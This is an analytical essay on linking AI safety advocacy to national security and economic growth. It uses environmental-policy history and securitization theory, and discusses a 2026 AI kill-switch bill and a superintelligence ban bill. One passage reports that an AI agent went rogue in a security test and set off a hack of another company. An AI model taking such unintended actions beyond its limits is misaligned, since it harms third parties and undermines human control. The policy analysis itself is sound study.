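# Can AI safety be tied to national security and economic growth without losing its substance?

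## What would it mean for AI safety to attach itself to state aims?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Companies and universities do some of this work. Other parts need a government, since only a government can sign a treaty, keep a product off the market or oblige a firm to test it. Governments also keep order, defend their territory, collect taxes, try to make the economy grow and, in democracies, face the voters every few years.

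Advocates of AI safety can argue that the danger is grave enough to deserve action even if it sets back other goals, or they can tie their demands to something the government is already trying to do. For example, they can present safety tests as a defence against foreign hackers and reliable models as an export. The second approach is faster because the officials, the budget and the political case already exist. But a ministry that adopts a demand for its own reasons will also shape it to serve those reasons, and may drop the parts that do not.

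AI companies, like safety advocates, appeal to national security and economic growth. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from their policy submissions. OpenAI argued that rules made by individual US states could hinder the country's competitiveness and undermine its national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most capable models. But OpenAI and Anthropic also used national security to argue for government testing, proposing that federal agencies build the capacity to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

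### What advocates ask for

Advocates disagree about priorities, but most of their requests to governments fall under six headings:

- Testing: checks on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangerous abilities and behaviour, before and after release.
- Safeguards against misuse: measures that stop people from using a model to build weapons or attack computer networks, and that protect model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
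- Research on control: work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, and on noticing and stopping them when they do not.
- Power to halt a model: the technical means and the legal authority to shut a system down.
- Slower development: delays, caps or bans on building more capable systems.
- International limits: agreements that bind several countries at once.

Two bills from 2026 show different ways of connecting such demands to the state. In July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a model put human life or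 the economy at risk, Rozen reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). The trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI had said that one of its AI agents went rogue during a security test and set off a hack of the AI start-up Hugging Face.

The bill assigns a task that AI safety advocates have long requested to a department that already exists to protect the country. In September, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on a different kind of bill. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and create a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The government would have to give up a technology that many officials hope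 will bring wealth and military strength.

### State imperatives and two precedents

The idea of a state imperative may explain why governments might accept a shutdown power more readily than a ban. A state imperative is something a state must do to survive and stay stable. The idea is central to work on environmental politics by the political scientist John Dryzek and several co-authors, notably *Environmental transformation of the state* (Dryzek, Hunold and colleagues, 2002). A new government can drop its predecessor's enthusiasms, but it must still collect revenue. A demand that serves an imperative should therefore outlast the politicians who first took it up.

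*The environmental state and the glass ceiling of transformation* (Hausknost, 2019) summarizes the history behind the theory. The absolutist monarchies of early modern Europe had three imperatives: to keep order at home, to defend against enemies abroad and to raise the money for both. Economic growth became the fourth with the rise of a commercial class. Legitimation, the need to keep citizens' consent, became the fifth with mass democracy and the welfare state. On this account, each new imperative was added after a group that had stood outside the state, or against it, became part of it.

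The commercial class, or bourgeoisie, wanted profit. Monarchs had little reason to care about merchants' profits, but they had armies to pay, and richer merchants could be taxed more. Protecting property and trade therefore served the treasury. Once rulers depended on that income, a stagnant economy also threatened order and defence, so the state had to secure growth as an aim in its own right. The result was the liberal capitalist state. Hausknost stresses that the state could absorb the bourgeoisie's central interest, even though the bourgeoisie had ended feudal rule, because the revenue strengthened the state's older functions.

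Organized labour had little to offer a treasury, but it could disrupt. Industrial workers had little protection against unemployment, injury and old age, and states gave their unions and parties little say. As the movement grew, it threatened the stability of those states. Governments responded by extending democracy and providing social welfare, which cushioned workers against the shocks of a capitalist economy. With universal suffrage, elected governments could no longer serve only the owners of capital. They had to answer to all citizens and keep their consent in order to rule stably.

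Accounts differ on which state aim the labour movement attached itself to. Dryzek and colleagues wrote in 2002 that the working class could fit in with the state's emerging interest in legitimation, which meant curbing capitalism's instability and inequality. Hausknost, drawing on their later book, says workers aligned their wish for economic inclusion with the older imperative of growth. If labour attached itself to growth, a new movement must find a fit among the aims states already have. But if labour helped create the state's interest in legitimation, by making it dangerous to neglect, then a strong enough movement can add a new aim. Dryzek and colleagues hoped environmental protection would become such an aim, though Hausknost objects that a new imperative cannot contradict the old ones.

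Labour had to give up some of its aims for the state to adopt others. In Hausknost's reading, states could take on legitimation only to the extent that it helped to sustain growth, as the post-war welfare state did. Pensions and unemployment insurance met that condition, but common ownership of industry, which many socialists wanted at least as much, mostly did not.

These two cases are fairly thin evidence for a general rule, because both are successes chosen with hindsight. The theory can also become circular, since anyone can say afterwards that a demand the state adopted must have served one of its imperatives. Avoiding this requires naming the imperative beforehand and saying what the state would lose by ignoring the demand. AI safety advocates have expertise and perhaps the support of voters, but they lack the merchants' taxable wealth and the workers' ability to strike. AI companies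 have taxable wealth and also sell to armies, so on this theory the industry resembles the old bourgeoisie more than its critics do.

Subject to those cautions, this is a first guess at how the six demands line up with the five imperatives. Safeguards against misuse serve order and defence directly, and testing can serve both if it covers weapons and cyberattacks. A halt power protects order. Research on control might help growth if customers will pay for systems they can rely on. Slower development runs against growth and possibly defence, so its most likely support is public consent. International limits restrain a country's own defence unless its rivals accept them too, but much of the literature that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews treats strategic interests as something governance has to address alongside the risks. Linking safety to defence could also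 lead to securitization, in which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.

### Attachment and mere inclusion

Attachment means linking a movement's central demand to an existing state imperative. It is easy to confuse with inclusion, which requires only that officials let the group take part, such as through a seat on an advisory board, a slot at a hearing, or an invitation to comment on a draft.

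Suppose a health ministry consults AI safety researchers about diagnostic software, and the researchers use the consultation to ask for slower development of frontier models. Officials thank them, record the comment and change nothing. Nobody has behaved dishonestly, but the request doesn't affect anything the ministry has to protect, so officials can ignore it without consequences.

Dryzek (1996), in *Political Inclusion and the Dynamics of Democratization*, drew a similar line between authentic and symbolic inclusion. He argued that a group's entry into the state turns out well only if its defining concern fits an established or emerging state imperative and its entry does not weaken civil society, the associations and public argument outside government, too much. If either condition fails, Dryzek thought, the group may do more for democracy by opposing the state from outside. The second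 condition matters especially in a small field like AI safety. If a government institute hires many of the people who know how to test frontier models, few remain outside who can judge whether it tests them well.

Inclusion in policymaking changes the groups themselves. *The Perils of Political Inclusion* (Hunold, Schlosberg and colleagues, 2003) follows environmental organizations in the United States, Britain, Germany and Norway and describes two pressures on them. They may have to moderate their positions to suit the political mainstream, which state imperatives help to define. They may also have to become professional bureaucracies, with large full-time staffs, internal hierarchies and specialists in fundraising. Neither change is obviously bad. A professional organization can read a draft law overnight and send a lawyer to the hearing. But it also has salaries to pay and access to protect,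 which makes a public quarrel with the ministry riskier.

For this reason, theorists of attachment to state aims never recommended it on its own. *Green states and social movements* (Dryzek et al., 2003) makes the hoped-for transformation of the state depend on a movement that keeps confronting the state while engaging with it. *Political strategies of American environmentalism* (Schlosberg and Dryzek) also examines dual strategies alongside inclusion and outside opposition.

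### Hollowing out

A cause can attach itself to a state imperative and still lose most of what it wanted. It is hollowed out when its name and offices survive but its demands have narrowed, weakened or fallen below other aims. Two older bodies of research help define this idea more precisely.

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Combining the two answers gives four possible outcomes.

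| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accept the group | Full response | Co-optation |
| Opponents do not accept the group | Preemption | Collapse |

In AI policy, co-optation would mean that ministers quote safety researchers and appoint them to boards, but no company has to do anything differently. Under preemption, a government frightened by cyberattacks would make testing compulsory without speaking to the people who proposed it. AI safety advocates could accept preemption more easily than a trade union could, because their aim is to prevent harm and credit hardly matters to them. The problem comes later, when officials revise the rule and nobody involved remembers its purpose.

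Gamson also asked why some groups did better than others, but these findings are less secure. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) recounts that groups with a single demand succeeded more often than groups with several, and that later reanalyses found an advantage for groups that did not seek to displace their opponents. On that evidence, a narrow request for testing should fare better than a request to ban a company's main line of research. But Jack Goldstone reworked the same data in 1980 and concluded that organization and tactics made no difference and that success depended on the timing of broad national crises. If Goldstone is right, skilful framing matters less than having a bill ready when something goes wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced within days of the OpenAI incident, fits that explanation about as well as it fits the theory of imperatives. Other critics objected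 to the large share of trade unions in Gamson's sample and to the study's static design. The static design is the bigger limitation here, because a movement can win a full response and still lose the substance of what it won over the next ten years.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how that happens inside an agency. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 as a federal corporation to build dams, control floods, generate power and improve farming in a poor region of the American South. The TVA faced powerful enemies, and its leaders adopted a doctrine of working through "grass-roots" institutions. It entrusted its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organization of mainly better-off farmers. These allies helped to protect the TVA and gained influence over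 its policy in exchange. The TVA came to side with them against other federal farm agencies, and it retreated from a plan to keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organization absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to ward off threats to its existence. In Gamson's table, the word describes challengers who are let in but gain nothing, whereas at the TVA the outsiders gained a good deal and the organization that admitted them changed. Loterre's entry *cooptation*, taken from the *Encyclopedia of Governance*, covers both possibilities. Absorbing adversaries can be symbolic, with no effect on what the organization does, or it can lead to goal displacement, where resources go to purposes other than the original ones. A government AI safety body runs both risks. Officials may invite advocates in and ignore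 them. The body may also come to depend on AI companies for access to models, or on a security agency for its budget, and change its goals to suit them.

*Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis of the TVA, is one rival to Selznick's account. It gives more weight to the conflicts of the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and what it calls "ruthless domination". An agency can lose its purpose through political conflict as well as through bargaining.

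### Five checks

The five checks below describe what to look for in a particular AI agency. They are this report's own, because neither Gamson's table nor Selznick's history provides such guidance.

- Scope: which dangers does the body still cover?
- Strength: does it still require anything costly, such as a delayed release or an expensive repair? A promise that a company would have kept anyway counts for little.
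- Priority: when safety conflicts with another aim of the host, which one yields? Only an actual conflict can answer this, so quiet years are weak evidence.
- Independence: can the body criticize the ministry that houses it and the companies it relies on?
- Openness: can outsiders verify what it has found and done?

Each comparison is with the body's own earlier practice or founding demands, because no real agency would meet an ideal standard. A change on one check is not necessarily a loss. For example, a tester who learns how to make a pathogen more deadly should keep the method secret.

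A hypothetical country sets up an Office for Model Safety inside its science ministry. Three years later, after a wave of cyberattacks, the government moves the office to the interior ministry, quadruples its budget and gives it legal powers.

| Check | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misuse, accidents and loss of control | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Strength | Companies volunteer models for testing | Companies must submit models and repair serious faults before release |
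| Priority | No conflict has arisen | The office finds a serious fault in a model that the police have ordered, and the minister lets the purchase go ahead on time |
| Independence | The director publicly criticizes a government chatbot | The minister's staff approve every public statement |
| Openness | Full test reports, with methods | A yearly list of the models tested |

The office has kept its name and become far more powerful. Someone whose main worry is terrorists using chatbots could reasonably count the move a success, at least until the incident with the police. Someone who fears loss of control could reasonably disagree, because the office has stopped working on that problem and its new legal powers do not help with it. Combining the five results into a single score would hide this disagreement and how the checks affect one another. For example, without the full test reports, nobody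 outside the ministry is likely to learn that the minister overruled the testers.

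## What happened when environmentalism was tied to economic growth?

Environmentalism has been tied to economic growth for longer than almost any other cause, though many early environmentalists did not want that link. In the 1960s, after two decades of rapid growth, people in industrial countries could see smog, poisoned rivers and dying trees, and the new movement blamed the industrial economy as a whole. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, warned that population and industry could not keep expanding on a finite planet. Governments that relied on growth for jobs and tax revenue had little use for that message, but during the 1980s some of them found an environmental message they could use.

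### Pollution as waste

Ecological modernization is a view and a style of policy. Its supporters hold that environmental protection is compatible with economic growth and even good for it. The idea goes back to the German academics Joseph Huber and Martin Jänicke. The Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer gave it a much-quoted definition in 1995, which *Ecological modernisation, American style* (2008) reproduces. By that definition, ecological modernizers accept that environmental damage has structural causes but assume that existing political, economic and social institutions can learn to look after the environment, so capitalism doesn't have to be replaced.

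The economic reasoning starts with waste, which includes fuel, metals and solvents that a factory bought and could not sell. If a regulator limits emissions, engineers have to re-examine the process and may find a version that pollutes less and uses less material. The rule also creates customers for filters and cleaner machines. Firms in the first country to adopt it learn to build this equipment early and can export it when other countries follow. Dryzek adds in *Designs for Environmental Discourse Revisited* that a clean environment supplies industry with healthy workers and clean water.

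The sociologist Arthur Mol, another leading writer on ecological modernization, treats technology as central to it. The laws of the 1970s mostly made firms clean up after production. Ecological modernizers wanted firms to prevent pollution at the design stage, where prevention could pay for itself.

Some companies have found that environmental protection pays. In 1994 the head of Interface, the world's largest maker of commercial carpets, promised to make the business greener. By 2008 Interface was turning old carpet into new, had halved the energy it used in manufacturing and was making more money than before. But Interface is a hand-picked success, and companies make their cheapest savings first. Dryzek sees the same pattern in whole countries. The first environmental laws, around 1970, brought clear improvements at an affordable cost. By the 1980s people were arguing over whether further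 rules were worth their cost. Once a rule threatens profits, investors may go elsewhere, and a government that fears a downturn will hesitate to pass it. The claim that protection pays is therefore most convincing for the earliest measures.

### Acid rain in West Germany

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and can fall in rain hundreds of kilometres away. In the 1970s West Germany dealt with the gas mainly by building taller chimneys, which improved the air near power stations but sent the pollution elsewhere. Sweden presented evidence of the damage at a United Nations conference in 1972, but West Germany resisted binding international cuts for another ten years. Sprinz and Wahl's *Reversing Course* describes a 1975 meeting at which Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, industrial leaders and trade unions agreed to put the economy first during the recession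 that followed the oil crisis. The government began no further environmental legislation until 1978.

West Germany changed its position on acid rain because of damage to its own forests. In 1979 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and colleagues published research linking sulphur dioxide to dying forests. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on the damage in November 1981, and a government report the next year found damage in 7.7% of the forest area. Forests have a special place in German culture, and the story spread quickly. The Green Party won its first seats in the federal parliament in early 1983, taking votes that both the Social Democrats and the conservatives considered their own. Sprinz and Wahl rate the Greens' influence on acid rain policy as extremely high, above that of environmental groups or the state government of Bavaria, where many of the damaged forests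 were.

In 1982 about 70% of West Germany's sulphur dioxide emissions came from power stations and large industrial boilers, according to a paper of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The 1983 Ordinance on Large Combustion Plants therefore targeted these sources. It limited coal- and oil-fired plants above 300 megawatts to 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of waste gas. Smaller plants had a limit of 2,000 milligrams, which they could meet by burning low-sulphur fuel.

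Meyer-Renschhausen explains in *Das amerikanische Recht der Luftreinhaltung* that the treatment of old plants mattered most. Earlier rules had set general emission limits only for new plants, although the old ones did most of the damage. The ordinance gave about 1,500 existing plants fixed deadlines to meet the standard for new ones, with exceptions only for those close to retirement. In practice, every large old plant that stayed open had to install equipment to remove sulphur from its waste gas.

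West German emissions of sulphur dioxide fell by 74%, or 2.3 million tonnes, between 1980 and 1994. The cut expected in the early 1980s was about a third. Sprinz and Wahl give a fall of 58% from 1980 to 1993, but their figures include East Germany, where the rules applied only from reunification in 1990. The Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency, credits the ordinance with a fall of 89% in the western states by 1993, though that figure may refer only to the plants the ordinance covered. Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway as nuclear power replaced coal.

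The cost was modest for the economy as a whole but heavy for the electricity industry. Sprinz and Wahl cite a model in which a 30% cut would cost 1.4 billion marks a year, about 0.05% of West German GDP. The estimate for the much deeper cuts that united Germany accepted in 1994 was 4.8 billion marks, or 0.14%. But West German electricity companies spent 23.6 billion marks on environmental protection between 1983 and 1989, about a quarter of all their investment. By comparison, damage to buildings and other materials alone cost an estimated 3–4 billion marks a year.

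Makers of pollution-control equipment gained. German firms adapted Japanese technology, developed their own and sold it abroad. Because German manufacturers already had a catalytic converter that worked well, the car industry came to accept the devices, which clean exhaust gas, on the understanding that the whole European Community would require them. The German government also pressed for a European directive on large combustion plants, so that competitors in neighbouring countries would bear similar costs.

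This is close to what ecological modernizers would predict, but the order of events does not quite fit their theory. Public alarm and electoral competition produced the ordinance, so the initial push came from legitimation rather than the hope of exports. The economics ministry had resisted stricter controls. Low overall costs and export sales then made the policy easier to keep and extend. Politicians also acted on an incomplete diagnosis. Scientists came to agree that air pollution contributed to forest damage, along with pests, storms and climate, but never settled how much.

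An alliance with industry can also distort an environmental rule. Dryzek recalls an American case in which environmentalists from the western states joined eastern coal producers to campaign for a rule that would make every coal-fired power station install sulphur-removing equipment, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Western mines, which sold low-sulphur coal, lost their natural advantage. The policy protected the eastern mines' market and kept the West pristine, but the East stayed polluted.

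### Who led, and why

Dryzek and his co-authors compared the environmental records of the United States, Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom from 1970 to the early 2000s. They chose these countries because each dealt with organized groups differently.

| Country | How the state treated environmental groups | Record |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Let any group lobby, without giving it a formal role | Pioneer around 1970, then overtaken |
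| Norway | Funded moderate groups and gave them seats on official committees | Overtook the United States |
| Germany | Kept the movement mostly outside policymaking until the late 1980s | Leader by the early 2000s |
| United Kingdom | Actively shut groups out in the 1980s | Laggard throughout |

The American lead in environmental policy began under President Richard Nixon, amid protest against the Vietnam War and wider discontent. Environmental laws offered the government a way to win back some public consent without giving up much, which tied environmentalists' aims to the government's need for legitimacy. When the unrest faded, they had no comparable tie to economic growth. In 1992 the first President Bush dismissed much of the agenda of the Rio environmental summit as a threat to the American economy. President Clinton then set up a Council on Sustainable Development, where business and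 environmental groups deliberated for six years and recommended more than 140 actions. *Ecological modernisation, American style* reports that the administration seriously considered very few of them.

Ecological modernization took hold more easily in northern Europe, where governments, businesses and moderate environmentalists were used to bargaining. Norway gave environmental groups an early say through official committees, but this left few activists outside the committees to press for more. The German movement had little access to officials and built its own organizations and expertise. During the 1980s, German governments cancelled nuclear power projects while the anti-nuclear movement was still shut out of policymaking. When ecological modernization later gave moderate German environmentalists a way in, they already had a strong movement behind them. British officials, by contrast,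 were unwilling to introduce new sulphur dioxide controls in 1983 because they did not think acidification was a serious problem in Britain, according to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983).

Comparing four countries cannot settle the matter, because they differ in many other ways. Germany's voting system gives a party seats in proportion to its votes once it passes 5%, which is how the Greens entered parliament. In Britain, the Greens won about 15% of the vote in the 1989 European election but no seats. A British government could therefore ignore green voters more safely than a German one, whatever it thought about committees and consultation.

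Dryzek et al. still wanted a movement that confronted the state, and Dryzek gives two reasons. First, when ecological modernization is left to experts, it tends to mean better machines, which are not enough if people use more of them. A car that burns less fuel does little good if there are more cars and each travels further. The engineers and officials working on the engine are unlikely to ask how many cars there should be, so somebody else has to. Second, environmental risks threaten a government's legitimacy only when an opposition makes an issue of them, so a movement that moves entirely into government weakens the pressure that got it there.

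### The glass ceiling

Hausknost thinks a barrier in the structure of the state keeps environmental protection from becoming a state imperative, and calls it a glass ceiling because it is invisible until someone hits it.

The argument is that a sustainability imperative would conflict with the state's older imperatives. If people deliberately consumed less, shops would sell less, firms would employ fewer people and the treasury would collect less tax, which would damage nearly everything else the state has to do. A sustainability imperative would also reverse a long rise in societies' use of energy and materials. Growth became a state aim in the age of coal, and mass welfare in the age of oil and gas, and both increased that use. That leaves the state with ecological modernization, which makes production cleaner without slowing it down.

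Hausknost then distinguishes the surroundings people live in from the condition of the planet. Voters notice dirty air, unsafe food and the loss of a local wood, but they do not directly notice changes in the nitrogen cycle. They also value incomes, travel and consumer choice as part of a good life. An elected government will therefore act on a planetary problem when the problem starts to spoil everyday life or when the remedy improves everyday life, but rarely when the remedy makes everyday life worse.

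From about 1965 to 1990, rich states cleaned up the environment their citizens lived in, with considerable success. But greenhouse gas emissions, resource use and damage to ecosystems abroad kept rising, partly because their citizens were buying more imported goods. From around 1990, governments adopted sustainable development and relied on voluntary schemes, product labels, incentives and some taxes. These measures did not restrict growth or consumer choice, and Hausknost judges that they achieved very little for the planet.

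Hausknost argues that the first success reduced the pressure for the second, because the state had fixed the problems that gave the movement its mass support. As rivers became cleaner, people came to believe that a growing economy could solve its environmental problems, and the wider critique of industrial society no longer connected to anything voters could see. Many environmental organizations moved from attacking the system to offering expertise on particular problems, since that was how to gain influence.

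Hausknost argues that corporate lobbying matters, but that removing the lobbyists would not be enough because voters also want the consumption that does the damage. Hausknost's chapter *When the lifeworld colonises the system* cites a Swedish survey in which people particularly disliked policies that set upper limits, a group that includes income caps and taxes on meat. The chapter suggests that explicit limits are so hard to defend because people can blame the government for rationing meat, whereas high market prices seem to be nobody's decision.

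It is hard to test whether clean rivers made people complacent, because voters might have neglected the climate anyway. The ozone layer is a partial counterexample. Its destruction was global and invisible, yet governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals responsible, and later to phase them out. Producers developed substitutes that kept refrigerators working. This is consistent with Hausknost's theory, since nobody's daily life got worse. But the ozone case suggests that the ceiling on what governments can do depends on the available substitutes, which can change within a decade or two.

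### Growth with falling emissions

The glass ceiling matters less if economies can grow while their environmental damage shrinks, which researchers call absolute decoupling. In relative decoupling, damage still rises, but more slowly than output. For carbon dioxide, it also matters how emissions from traded goods are counted. Production-based figures count what a country emits on its own territory, while consumption-based figures add the emissions from making its imports and subtract those from making its exports. A country that closes its steelworks and buys steel from abroad improves only its production-based figure.

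In 2020, Helmut Haberl and colleagues published a systematic review of 835 studies. They found that relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gases, but absolute decoupling was rare, and the rates observed were too slow for the large, rapid cuts that climate targets require.

Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found in a 2023 study that 11 of 36 high-income countries cut their consumption-based carbon dioxide emissions between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew. At the rates they achieved, these 11 would on average need more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95%. In that time, they would emit 27 times their fair share of what the world could still release while limiting warming to 1.5°C.

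Simple arithmetic shows why the times are so long. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year and its emissions per unit of output fall by 3.5%. Since 1.02 × 0.965 is about 0.984, total emissions fall by 1.6% a year, and a 95% cut takes about 190 years. To make that cut in 25 years, total emissions would have to fall by about 11% a year, which requires a fall of about 13% a year in emissions per unit of output. If growth stopped and technology improved at the old pace, the cut would still take 84 years. Growth makes the task harder, as its critics say, but ending it would not be nearly enough without much faster technical change.

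Two features of Vogel and Hickel's calculation make the result look especially bleak. They divide the remaining carbon budget by population, which is a moral choice, though a defensible one. They also project past rates forward, while supporters of green growth expect the rates to improve, and there is some sign of that. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual audit by climate scientists, reported in November 2025 that 35 countries had cut fossil emissions over a decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as a decade earlier. World fossil emissions still reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes that year. In a later chapter, Hausknost accepts that some advanced economies have begun to decouple in absolute terms, but objects that the change is too slow and too shallow.

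### Cheaper technology and capable officials

Solar power is the best evidence that policies aimed at economic growth can make greater environmental protection possible. In 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a fixed price for twenty years, well above the market rate, which created demand for panels that few people would otherwise have bought. China's national and local governments then supported factories on a massive scale because they wanted an export industry. Between 2010 and 2023 the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90%, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The price of battery packs fell by a similar proportion, partly because of subsidies for electric cars.

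Neither government had to ask its citizens to use less electricity. Cheap solar panels let a state cut emissions and please voters at once, and Hausknost's theory allows for this. Whether the ceiling still matters depends on the goal. If the goal is to replace fossil fuels, cheap solar power and batteries remove much of the conflict with growth, though not in aviation or cattle farming. If the goal is also to protect forests and reduce total material use, they remove much less of it, and mining for battery metals adds to the problem. Cheap clean energy can also be added to fossil energy instead of replacing it.

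Babić, Christesen and Hasselbalch (2025), in *What Can the Environmental State Actually Do?*, reply to Hausknost on the narrower of these goals. They accept that states face structural limits and conflicting demands, and that agencies often defend the status quo, but argue that this need not stop states from cutting carbon in line with the Paris climate agreement by mid-century. They point to what officials can do when agencies specialize, coordinate and have some freedom to act. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hausknost doubts that states can transform an entire way of life, while Babić and colleagues think states can decarbonize it.

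### How long the attachment lasted

The American record is mixed on whether the tie between environmentalism and economic growth outlasts changes of government, as it is supposed to. In the early 1980s President Reagan put people hostile to environmental regulation in charge of the Environmental Protection Agency, and enforcement suffered, but the main laws were not repealed. Mol notes in *The environmental nation state in decline* that many scholars have seen environmental authorities in rich countries losing power since about 2000.

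The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was a harder test, because Congress built it around growth. It offered tax credits for clean energy, electric cars and domestic factories, and most of the factory investment companies announced went to districts with Republican representatives. If tying climate policy to growth protects it, those representatives should have defended the credits. In July 2025 Congress passed a law, with only Republican votes, that ended the credit for buyers of electric cars within months and set early end dates for wind and solar support. It cut support for nuclear power and battery storage less. Local jobs were not enough to protect the rest, perhaps because growth can be pursued in many ways, and the 2025 law's supporters could argue that lower taxes and more oil and gas served it better.

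In April 2025, Canada ended its carbon charge on consumer fuels, although most households received more in rebates than they paid directly. It kept a carbon price for large industrial emitters. Hausknost's theory would lead us to expect this, because drivers saw the charge whenever they filled up, while few voters ever see an industrial carbon bill.

In the German car industry, environmentalism stayed tied to economic growth as long as firms expected to gain from it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax a rule that would have required all new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, and to require a 90% cut instead. German carmakers had pressed for the change, with their government's support. Forty years earlier the same industry had accepted catalytic converters because it expected to sell them to the rest of Europe. By 2025, however, Chinese manufacturers led in electric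 cars and were likely to gain more than German ones from a strict rule.

Cheap technology has proved harder to reverse than the policies that paid for it. A tariff can keep Chinese solar panels out of one country, but the factories and know-how remain, and other countries keep buying the panels.

### Which demands survived

Environmental demands did best when they called for something an engineer could install to remove a harm voters could see. Sulphur controls, clean rivers, unleaded petrol and limits on toxic chemicals all fit this description, and most lasted through recessions and hostile governments. Demands for cleaner technology also did well, sometimes extremely well, once a domestic industry expected to profit, but they were vulnerable when the profits went abroad. Taxes and charges succeeded less consistently and were weakest where households noticed them.

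Demands to consume less, cap the total use of materials or question growth achieved almost nothing. States also did little about damage that fell mainly on people in other countries or on other species, neither of whom vote. Many of the environmental ministries' rules did grow stricter and cost industry a good deal, so the ministries did not simply become hollow. By the five checks, they gained strength, but their scope left out much of what the early movement had wanted, and growth usually took priority over the environment when the two conflicted.

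For AI safety, the closest equivalent to a sulphur filter is a test or safeguard that a developer can add to a product without giving up the product. Such tests and safeguards may even sell abroad. A limit on how capable models may become is closer to a limit on consumption. Loss of control also resembles the planetary environmental problems more than the local ones, because people may see few signs of it in daily life until it is far advanced. Visible harms such as fraud and cyberattacks are likely to get attention sooner, and success against them could make the public feel safer than it is.

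## What changes when a problem is treated as a security threat?

Advocates can also appeal to the state's interest in order and defence by arguing that a problem threatens national security. Since the late 1980s, scholars of international relations have studied what happens when a government accepts such an argument. Much of this work uses securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other members of the Copenhagen School developed.

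### How an issue becomes a security matter

In most countries, road accidents kill far more people than terrorists do, but governments keep intelligence services for terrorism and not for traffic. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* argues that an issue's security status depends much more on who presents it as a threat to survival and who accepts that claim than on how many people it kills.

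Suppose an interior minister tells parliament that foreign hackers with AI tools could shut down the power grid, and asks for authority to seize AI models without a court order. In securitization theory, the minister is the securitizing actor, the hackers are the threat, and the nation is the referent object, the thing that needs protection. Parliament is the audience. Seizure without a court order is the exceptional measure, a step the usual rules forbid. The issue becomes a security issue when the audience accepts the claim, so if parliament refuses, the minister has made only a "securitizing move".

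Buzan and colleagues call the minister's claim a speech act, meaning that making the claim is itself an action as well as a description. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison with placing a bet, making a promise or naming a ship. The danger from the hackers may be real, but a minister who calls it a matter of survival is also asking to be released from the ordinary rules.

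*‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of later research, points out that the original theory includes little about the audience for a security claim. Tony Blair did not win the British public's support for invading Iraq in 2003, but parliament's approval was enough for the war to go ahead. For AI policy, this suggests that persuading the body that can authorize a measure may matter more than alarming voters. Scholars also disagree about how to tell that an audience has accepted a claim. A change in policy is one possible sign that outsiders can observe, though policies often change in small steps.

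Other researchers doubt that there is a sharp line between normal and exceptional politics, and study the routines of security agencies instead. They think an issue can come under security rules through budgets, databases and clearance procedures, without a minister declaring an emergency. AI testing could easily come under security rules this way.

### Why Wæver preferred ordinary politics

Wæver and colleagues used "desecuritization" for the opposite process, in which an issue moves from emergency handling back to normal political bargaining. They thought this was usually the better long-term aim. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) traces the idea partly to Wæver's analysis of détente, the easing of Cold War tensions.

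In ordinary politics, people can dispute whether a problem matters, what to do about it and who should pay. Calling the problem a security threat puts it beyond that dispute. It also gives the government a reason to withhold information, so people may never learn facts that would make them want to end the emergency. Those who accept the security claim are therefore taking it on trust. After some years, emergency measures can become routines that nobody feels obliged to defend, which makes them harder to reverse.

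*Reconstructing desecuritisation* separates issues that the state leaves alone, issues that it handles through public debate and spending, and issues that it treats as matters of security. Wæver preferred public debate and spending to either alternative. But an issue that loses its security status can also end up neglected. Megan MacKenzie found that after Sierra Leone's civil war, women who had fought missed out on the money and attention that went to male ex-combatants. A cause with little support in ordinary politics risks similar neglect if it gives up the security label.

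### A threat, a risk or a trade-off

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that treating a problem as a risk is a separate kind of politics, with its own advantages and dangers. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army at the border, while a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, such as houses on a flood plain. Governments meet threats with defence and deterrence, and risks with forecasts, prevention and preparation (Morsut and Engen, 2023, *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*). *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) adds normal policymaking, in which the survival of the state is not at stake and interested groups bargain over costs and benefits, as with schools.

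An imaginary case illustrates the differences. A company builds a model that finds flaws in software, and within a week the model finds one that would let an intruder into a program used by most of the country's hospitals.

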